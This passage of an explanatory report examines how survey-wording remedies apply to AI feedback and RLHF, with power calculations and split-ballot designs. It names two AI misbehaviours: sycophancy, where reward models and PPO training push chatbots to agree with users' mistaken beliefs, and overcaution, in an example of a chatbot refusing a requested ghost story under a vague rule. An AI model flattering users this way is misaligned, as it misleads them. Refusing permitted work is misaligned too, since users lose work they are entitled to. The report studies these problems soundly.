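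### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

Once the reward model is finished, further training makes high-scoring replies more common. In the idealised form analysed by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, each reply's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × score)

where β is the strength of optimisation. A higher β lets the chatbot move further from its starting point. A constant added to every score still cancels, but a stretched scale does not. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β.

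Training can turn a slight preference among annotators into something the chatbot does almost every time. Suppose a question leads annotators to prefer warm replies to equally good plain ones 55% of the time. The reward model will then score warm replies about 0.2 higher. If the chatbot originally gives half of its replies in each style, the share of warm replies will rise to 55% when β is 1, 73% when it is 5, and 98% when it is 20.

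The result also depends on how many replies were warm at the start. If only 1% were, the share would rise to just 1.2% at a β of 1 but to about 36% at a β of 20.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training through *best-of-N*, which means generating N replies and showing the user the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so a stretched scale has no effect. But a biased order does more damage as N grows, because the highest-scoring reply comes from further up the ranking.

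Shapira and colleagues studied *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. They added mistaken beliefs to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored all of them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score.

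They then applied best-of-N to a chatbot's own replies. As N grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement. It decreased on the other prompts, so optimisation also strengthens a preference for correcting the user. A chatbot trained with PPO was more sycophantic after that training than before it.

None of this tests question wording. Shapira and colleagues trace the problem to annotators who favour agreement, but their mathematics applies to any consistent gap in scores, including one caused by wording. The average gap reliably predicts which way training will push the chatbot only when optimisation is weak. Under strong optimisation, a few replies with extreme scores can outweigh the average and push the chatbot the other way.

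These results help explain why Bhatia and colleagues saw some positions hardly move. The same wording effect could almost vanish in a chatbot that training keeps close to its starting point and become obvious in one that developers optimise hard, so a developer cannot tell which will happen from the size of the effect in the labels alone.

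## Which survey remedies carry over

Survey researchers have developed several ways to prevent or at least measure wording effects. Most would cost little to try on AI feedback, but hardly anyone has tested whether they improve a trained model. The verdicts below therefore rest mainly on survey evidence and on how closely each kind of feedback resembles a survey.

| Remedy | Pairwise comparisons | Single labels and ratings | Public votes |
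|---|---|---|---|
| Item-specific questions | Already standard | Carries over | With changes |
| Opposite statements | Does not carry over | Carries over | With changes |
| "Don't know" and tie options | Carries over | Carries over | With changes |
| Cognitive interviews and trial runs | Carries over | Carries over | Carries over |
| Repeated items | Carries over | Carries over | With changes |
| Concrete cases | Already standard | Already standard | With changes |
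| Standing split ballot | With changes | Carries over | Carries over |
| Publishing the full questionnaire | With changes | With changes | Carries over |

### Options that name the thing being judged

An *item-specific question* has answer options that are degrees of the thing it asks about, such as "excellent" to "very bad" for health. An agree/disagree question states one position, such as "My overall health is excellent", and asks how far people agree with it.

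*Towards a reconsideration of the use of agree-disagree questions* (Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2021) explains why agree-disagree questions take more work to answer. Suppose the statement is that medical researchers work "extremely hard" to protect participants' privacy, and two people both think researchers work pretty hard. One may agree because "pretty hard" is close to "extremely hard", while the other may disagree because it falls short. If the question is "How hard do medical researchers work?", both can choose the nearest option.

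The strongest evidence for item-specific questions comes from Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*. They ran four experiments in the European Social Survey, which interviews random samples in many countries. Respondents answered three questions on a topic, then answered them again about an hour later, and randomly assigned groups got different formats. This let the researchers divide the variation in answers into people's opinions, habits tied to the format, and random error. They call the share that comes from opinions the question's *quality*.

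| Topic | Countries | Quality, item-specific | Quality, agreement or truth scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| How doctors treat patients (two of three questions) | 14 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.18–0.40 |
| Respondents' own jobs | 10 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.58–0.64 |
| How many immigrants to allow | 23 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.44–0.51 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.21–0.47 |

The table leaves out a question on whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients. The item-specific version of that question had a quality of only 0.21, while one agree/disagree version reached 0.48. Saris and colleagues suspect that people did not know what doctors hide from them, a problem that better answer options cannot fix.

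The advantage is probably smaller than the table suggests. For the first round of questions about how many immigrants to allow, the analysis assigns the item-specific format no format-related error in any of the 23 countries, which looks more like an assumption of the statistical model than a finding. When people answered the identical questions a second time, quality was 0.76 to 0.77, which is fairer to compare with 0.44 to 0.51. The questions also differed slightly in meaning between the two formats. One asked whether the country should allow many, some, a few or no immigrants, and the other whether it should allow "more". Someone who thinks the country already admits plenty could answer "many" and still disagree with "more".

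Later studies found less benefit. Dykema and colleagues reviewed 20 experiments. Three found that item-specific questions were more valid, meaning they better measured what researchers intended, and six found no consistent difference. On reliability, five favoured item-specific questions, two favoured agree/disagree questions and two found no difference. *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) used a large US election survey to compare the two formats on people's sense of political influence. The item-specific questions did no better, even among the respondents most likely to acquiesce. *UWSC study examines differences in data quality for agree-disagree and construct-specific questions*, from the University of Wisconsin Survey Center, describes an experiment with 64 people and calls the evidence more mixed than one might expect.

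All these measures concern differences between people. If a wording raised everyone's answer by the same amount, quality would stay the same, but the percentage of people in favour could change a great deal. A high-quality question can therefore still give a misleading estimate of support.

Annotators who compare replies already answer item-specific questions, because "much better" and "slightly better" name degrees of what is being judged. For ratings, a developer can easily replace "This reply is helpful: agree or disagree?" with "How helpful is this reply?" No published experiment appears to have tested that change on AI feedback, but the survey evidence gives little reason to expect harm.

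Public votes are harder to convert because every statement needs its own options. "An AI system should correct a user who says something false" could become "How often should an AI system correct a user who says something false?", with options from "never" to "always". Organisers could not write options for more than a thousand statements as participants submit them. They could instead use the agree/disagree votes to choose a shortlist, then put item-specific questions to a fresh sample. They would also have to decide in advance whether "usually" counts as support for the rule.

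### Opposite statements

Organisers who keep the agree/disagree format can also use a *balanced* questionnaire, as survey researchers often do. Half of the statements point each way, so a person who agrees with everything scores in the middle. Saris and colleagues object that there is no reason to think such people belong in the middle. They also found that some reversed statements work badly. On the two doctor questions in the table, quality was 0.37 to 0.40 for statements that doctors "usually" do something, but 0.18 to 0.20 for statements that they "rarely" do it.

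Ignoring acquiescence can be worse. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* reports 160 tests showing that acquiescence can badly distort the correlation between two attitudes and even reverse its direction.

In an invented example, 30% of people who answer sincerely want a chatbot to be blunt, 30% want it to be cautious, and 6% want both. That is less than the 9% expected if the two wishes were unrelated, so people who want one are less likely to want the other. Suppose a fifth of all respondents instead agree with every statement. Agreement with each wish rises to 44%, and 24.8% agree with both. That is more than the 19.4% expected from unrelated wishes, so the developer would wrongly conclude that people who want bluntness also tend to want caution. Balanced statements can help, but the same paper found that the results changed with the choice of statements and of statistical correction.

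Organisers can put a statement to a random half of the sample and its opposite to the other half. This avoids placing anyone in the middle and lets organisers estimate how many people agree with any statement they are shown, but it requires many votes. In Anthropic's 2023 process, surviving statements received at most 139 votes each on average. With about 70 votes on each version, the estimated share of acquiescers for one statement would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Organisers could still pair a few dozen statements with their opposites and estimate acquiescence for the process as a whole. They would then know roughly how much to discount the overall consensus, but not which statements owed their place to acquiescence.

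Splitting annotators between opposite wordings of a question works better for yes/no labels. A developer can ask half of the annotators whether a reply is safe and the other half whether it is unsafe, without buying extra labels. This remedy does not suit pairwise comparisons because "Which is better?" and "Which is worse?" are not reliable opposites.

### "Don't know" and ties

There is some evidence that annotators don't use a "don't know" option to avoid effort. That is the usual objection to offering one, and annotators paid per task have an obvious reason to do it. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which half of the labellers could answer "don't know". Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. In another study they cite, annotators could flag labels they were uncertain about. They used the flag more for some genres of text, and the trained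 model also struggled with those genres, so developers could use the flags to predict where the model would have trouble.

Members of the public seem to need the "not sure" option more. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the survey researcher Eileen Yam said that on some questions about AI, the share who choose it reaches the high teens or low twenties in percentage terms. If 20% of people have no opinion, organisers need a quarter more respondents to collect the same number of opinions. Offering the option still seems worthwhile, because it keeps invented opinions out of a constitution.

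Developers can test for low effort by adding pairs with an obvious winner. An annotator who marks a tie between a reply that says to boil an egg for eight minutes and one that says three hours is probably not reading the replies. If few annotators do this, the remaining ties are useful. Developers can train the reward model with each tie counted as half a win for each reply, which pulls the two scores together.

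Public votes often already have a "pass" button, but group-aware consensus counts passes against a statement. Organisers could instead report the share of passes separately and calculate agreement among the remaining voters, requiring a minimum number of votes so that a few enthusiasts cannot get a rule adopted.

### Finding out what people thought the question meant

None of these changes helps if people misunderstand the question. In a *cognitive interview*, a researcher asks someone to answer a draft question, then restate the question in their own words and explain how they reached their answer. Eckman and colleagues write that survey teams can spend weeks or months drafting, testing and revising questions this way. The teams then run the survey on a small group and check response times and the share of "don't know" answers. Eckman and colleagues propose the same procedure for annotation.

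Interviews can also reveal misreadings that consistency checks miss, such as when an annotator always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". If 20% of annotators misunderstand a term, a random sample of 15 has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁵) of including at least one of them. If 10% do, the chance is 79%. The interviewer must still recognise the misreading when it comes up. Fifteen people are too few to show how common a misreading is or how much it changes the labels, so interviews are a way to improve a question before measuring its effect.

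The method carries over to every kind of feedback, and the survey of AI values that needed five trial runs shows why it is worth the delay. Survey respondents usually see a question once, but annotators may apply it hundreds of times and gradually develop their own rules for hard cases, so a developer should interview some of them again after a few hundred labels. Interviewing engineers who helped write a guideline reveals little about how annotators will read it, because the engineers already know what it is supposed to mean.

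### Asking the same thing twice

Developers can also check for weak or missing preferences by showing annotators the same item again. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, repeating an item in a later session can reveal non-attitudes, repeating it in different words can reveal constructed preferences, and randomising the order of the options can reveal satisficing. They accept that doing this for every item would cost too much, but argue that repeating a small subset would still be informative. In their data on harm ratings, demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the difference in annotators' consistency, so it would be hard to predict who needs checking.

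Identical repeats and reworded repeats are most useful together. Suppose annotators reverse 15% of their choices when they see a comparison again with the same question, and 22% when the question is reworded. The 7-point difference is evidence that the new wording affects their choices. Without the identical repeats, a developer might attribute the full 22% to the wording.

The repeats should be far enough apart for people to forget their first answers. Saris and colleagues cite research suggesting a gap of at least 20 minutes, and laboratory studies in which people could not remember attitudes they had reported an hour earlier. A later session would be safer for annotation, because a strange or upsetting reply is easier to remember than a point on a scale.

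In *Measurement error when surveying issue positions*, Backström, Cernat and colleagues (2025) used this method with 3,175 members of a Finnish online panel. They asked for opinions on ten political proposals twice in the same month, varying the number of points on the scale and whether it started with "good" or "bad". On average, 76% of the variation in answers reflected people's positions and 23% was random error. Acquiescence and the format of the scale contributed very little.

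If annotators are similar to the Finnish survey's respondents, inconsistency in single answers will be a larger problem than acquiescence, and collecting more answers per item will reduce it. But the survey asked whether proposals were good or bad, which may have limited acquiescence. Its method also compares variation between people, so it would miss a wording effect that shifted everyone's answers equally.

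Repeated questions suit annotation better than most surveys, because the same annotators come back to work for days or weeks. If a project repeats 5% of its 10,000 comparisons, and annotators reverse their choice on about a fifth of the repeats, the estimated reversal rate has a standard error of about 2 points. A public vote usually reaches each person once, so organisers would have to pay to contact some of them again.

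### Cases in place of principles

People can agree with a vague principle even when they would apply it differently. One remedy is to ask about concrete cases, as OpenAI did when it had the public rank replies. Ghafouri and colleagues think that comparing two actual outputs can be more direct than answering a question about abstract preferences. No published experiment appears to have compared a constitution made from votes on principles with one made from judgements of cases.

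In a public vote, specific cases probably work best alongside the principle. People who agree that an AI should not be scary could then be asked whether it should write a ghost story when a user requests one. If most support the rule and also want the story, organisers learn from a few extra questions that the rule needs an exception, instead of finding out when the finished chatbot refuses.

The choice of cases can bias the result too. Eckman and colleagues cite survey research which found that when a question's examples include only common things, people tend to leave out less common ones. Someone who sees a rule about medical advice illustrated with headaches and colds may not think about overdoses. Organisers should therefore include unusual cases, and some in which following the rule has a downside.

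Cases also need careful wording. The two nearly equivalent prompts about sabotaging a reactor received average harm scores 15 points apart. Using only one version of each case would move the wording problem from the principles to the cases, so organisers should write several versions and show each to a random part of the sample. Someone then has to turn the judgements into a rule, which participants should see before the organisers adopt it.

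### A split ballot that keeps running

Developers often reword their instructions mid-project. A *standing split ballot* would let them measure the effect of each change. The developer keeps two forms of the question in use and randomly assigns each annotator to one form when they join. Both groups judge the same replies, and the software records which form the annotator saw for every label. To try a new wording, the developer replaces one of the forms.

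The number of labels needed depends on the size of the effect the developer wants to detect. For two proportions p₁ and p₂, the number of independent answers per form is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives 80% *power*, meaning the test will detect a real effect of the chosen size four times out of five. For a 5-point difference around 50%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.5/0.05², or about 1,570 answers per form. Detecting a 10-point difference would take a quarter as many.

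Labels from the same annotator are not independent, so a labelling project needs more labels than it would if they were. The clustering adjustment used earlier for the hate speech layouts multiplies the number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of labels per annotator and ρ is the correlation between labels from the same annotator. With 50 labels per annotator and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. The developer therefore needs about 5,400 labels from 109 annotators for each form.

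| Labels per annotator | Labels per form | Annotators per form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,570 | 1,570 |
| 10 | 2,280 | 228 |
| 50 | 5,400 | 109 |
| 200 | 17,200 | 86 |

Extra labels from the same people soon stop helping. Even if every annotator worked for months, the developer would need at least 79 of them per form to reliably detect a 5-point effect this way, so a team of 40 would be too small.

Smaller teams could have each annotator use both forms on different replies. Each person's general strictness would then affect both forms equally and cancel out. With 25 labels on each form, about 60 annotators in total would be enough, compared with 218 in the first design, provided that the wording affects everyone about equally. However, people who have seen "Which reply should an assistant give?" may keep it in mind when they see "Which reply do you prefer?", which would hide part of the effect.

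For yes/no labels, the developer can compare the share of replies that each group marks as harmful. In pairwise comparisons, if software randomises the sides, annotators will choose the left-hand reply about half the time under any wording, so that figure can't be used to detect a wording effect. The developer has to choose a feature beforehand, such as length, warmth or caution, and compare how often the reply with more of it wins. This would miss a wording effect on any other feature.

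The developer would have bought most of the labels anyway, so the extra work is writing a second form and keeping records. Developers should also fix the dates of their tests in advance, because testing each week's labels separately at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm every 20 weeks even if the two forms worked identically.

### Publishing the question

A split ballot helps the developer, but outsiders also need to know what people were asked. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent US surveys about AI for Our World in Data. This was possible because all five organisations publish their full question wording with the results.

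Published wording can also help readers spot a break in a trend. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. Roser notes that the 2021 question began with a short definition and mentioned "artificial intelligence computer programs", while the later one mentioned only "artificial intelligence (AI)". Pew treats the results as one trend. That may well be right, but readers can judge it only because they can see both versions.

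Interpreting a survey result requires information about the sample as well as the wording. Roser included only surveys that had recruited people at random, and illustrates why with an example. In a poll that anyone could sign up for, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

Organisers of a public vote can follow these surveys' practice directly. For annotation, the questionnaire includes the guideline, its examples, the screen layout and any clarifications from chat rooms, each with the dates when it applied. If a company worries that publishing the exact line between allowed and forbidden content would help people get around a filter, it could give the passages that define that line to independent auditors and publish the rest. The question annotators answered when comparing two replies is rarely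 that sensitive.

### When two wordings disagree

Roser found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every survey, whatever the question, but the size of the gap varied considerably. Figures for four of the five surveys come from Roser, Pew, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* and Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

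| Survey (2026) | What people judged | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March | More harm or more good | 55% | 34% |
| Gallup and Bentley University, May | More harm or more good | Nearly 40% | 9% |
| Pew, June | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg, June–July | Effect on the US over the next decade | 42% | 17% |

The surveys reliably show that negative answers outnumber positive ones, but not whether most Americans are negative, because two found a negative majority and two did not. The ratio of negative to positive answers runs from about 1.6 in the Quinnipiac poll to nearly 6 in Pew's. Part of the reason is the middle option, which 37% chose in Pew's survey. The surveys also differed in their dates and methods (Quinnipiac interviewed people by telephone), so the table does not isolate the effect of wording as a split ballot would.

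The same distinction applies to AI feedback. If reply A beats reply B under every reasonable wording, the developer can train on that preference with some confidence, even if A's share of the votes varies. A rule that needs 60% support, or a filter that blocks whatever most annotators call harmful, depends on the vote share itself, which is much more sensitive to wording.

When two wordings of a question produce different verdicts, the developer can average them, report the range, or decide which construct the question was meant to measure. The choice depends on whether a consistent person could have good reason to answer the two wordings differently.

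When there is no reason to trust one wording more than another, it is reasonable to average the judgements collected under each. For example, "nine facts in ten right" and "one in ten wrong" may push judgements in opposite directions, and neither wording is clearly more trustworthy. The developer should give the two forms equal weight, rather than let the weighting depend on how many labels were bought under each. Averaging does not help if both wordings push judgements in the same direction.

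If a consistent person could answer two wordings differently, the average of the answers may not measure anything useful. For example, an average of what annotators like and what they think an assistant should say measures neither. The developer has to decide whether the system should follow people's tastes or their views about proper conduct, and should record that decision, because it can't be settled by collecting more data.

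Reporting the range is best when nobody can tell which case applies. In the invented vote on whether an AI system should "correct" or "contradict" users, organisers could report support of 54% to 62% and mark the rule as unsettled. Reporting only the 58% average would hide that the outcome depends on which verb the question uses. In RLHF, developers could do the equivalent by training only on pairs where the same response wins under both wordings. This makes the data more robust but removes the close cases, which may be the ones the developer most needs to settle.

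### Language models as trial respondents

Developers could save time by trying out question wordings on a language model before testing them on people, but the model may not react to wording as people do. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2024), Tjuatja and colleagues gave nine models pairs of survey questions that differed in ways known to affect people's answers, such as using "forbid" instead of "allow". The models generally failed to reproduce the human pattern, especially those trained with RLHF. Some also changed their answers in response to alterations, such as typing errors, that made no significant difference to people's answers.

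Those models are now old, and newer ones may imitate people better. A more basic problem is that simulated respondents also need instructions, and the wording of those can matter too. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.2, a moral outlook and had them respond to 62 political statements. It measured how far a model's position moved between rejecting and endorsing utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one with the greatest overall benefit. On a test that scores economic and social views from −10 to +10, the average distance was 3.7 points when the model answered for itself, 5.4 when it predicted the answers of someone with the assigned outlook, and 6.1 when it played a political strategist trying to win that person's vote.

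Yuan and colleagues' results show that a developer could get a different forecast just by describing the simulated person differently. The study did not compare the simulated answers with human ones, so it cannot show which instruction, if any, produces a realistic respondent.

A developer with a standing split ballot could check such forecasts by having the model predict the effect of each new wording before the human labels arrived. After 20 or 30 comparisons, the developer would know how far to trust it. The test should use the developer's own unpublished questions, because a model may have been trained on the results of famous experiments, such as "forbid" and "allow", and could simply repeat them. Until a model passes, its most reliable use is probably proofreading, which doesn't require it to imitate people. For example, it could flag a guideline that tells annotators to use a scale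 from 0 to 2 and then describes point 7.

When the judge in training is a language model rather than a person, as it is when developers train a chatbot on a constitution, organisers can run wording experiments on the same model whose answers will count. Before training, they could have it compare the same thousand pairs of replies under "Choose the response that is least scary" and under a version with an exception for users who ask to be frightened, then read every pair on which its choices differ.
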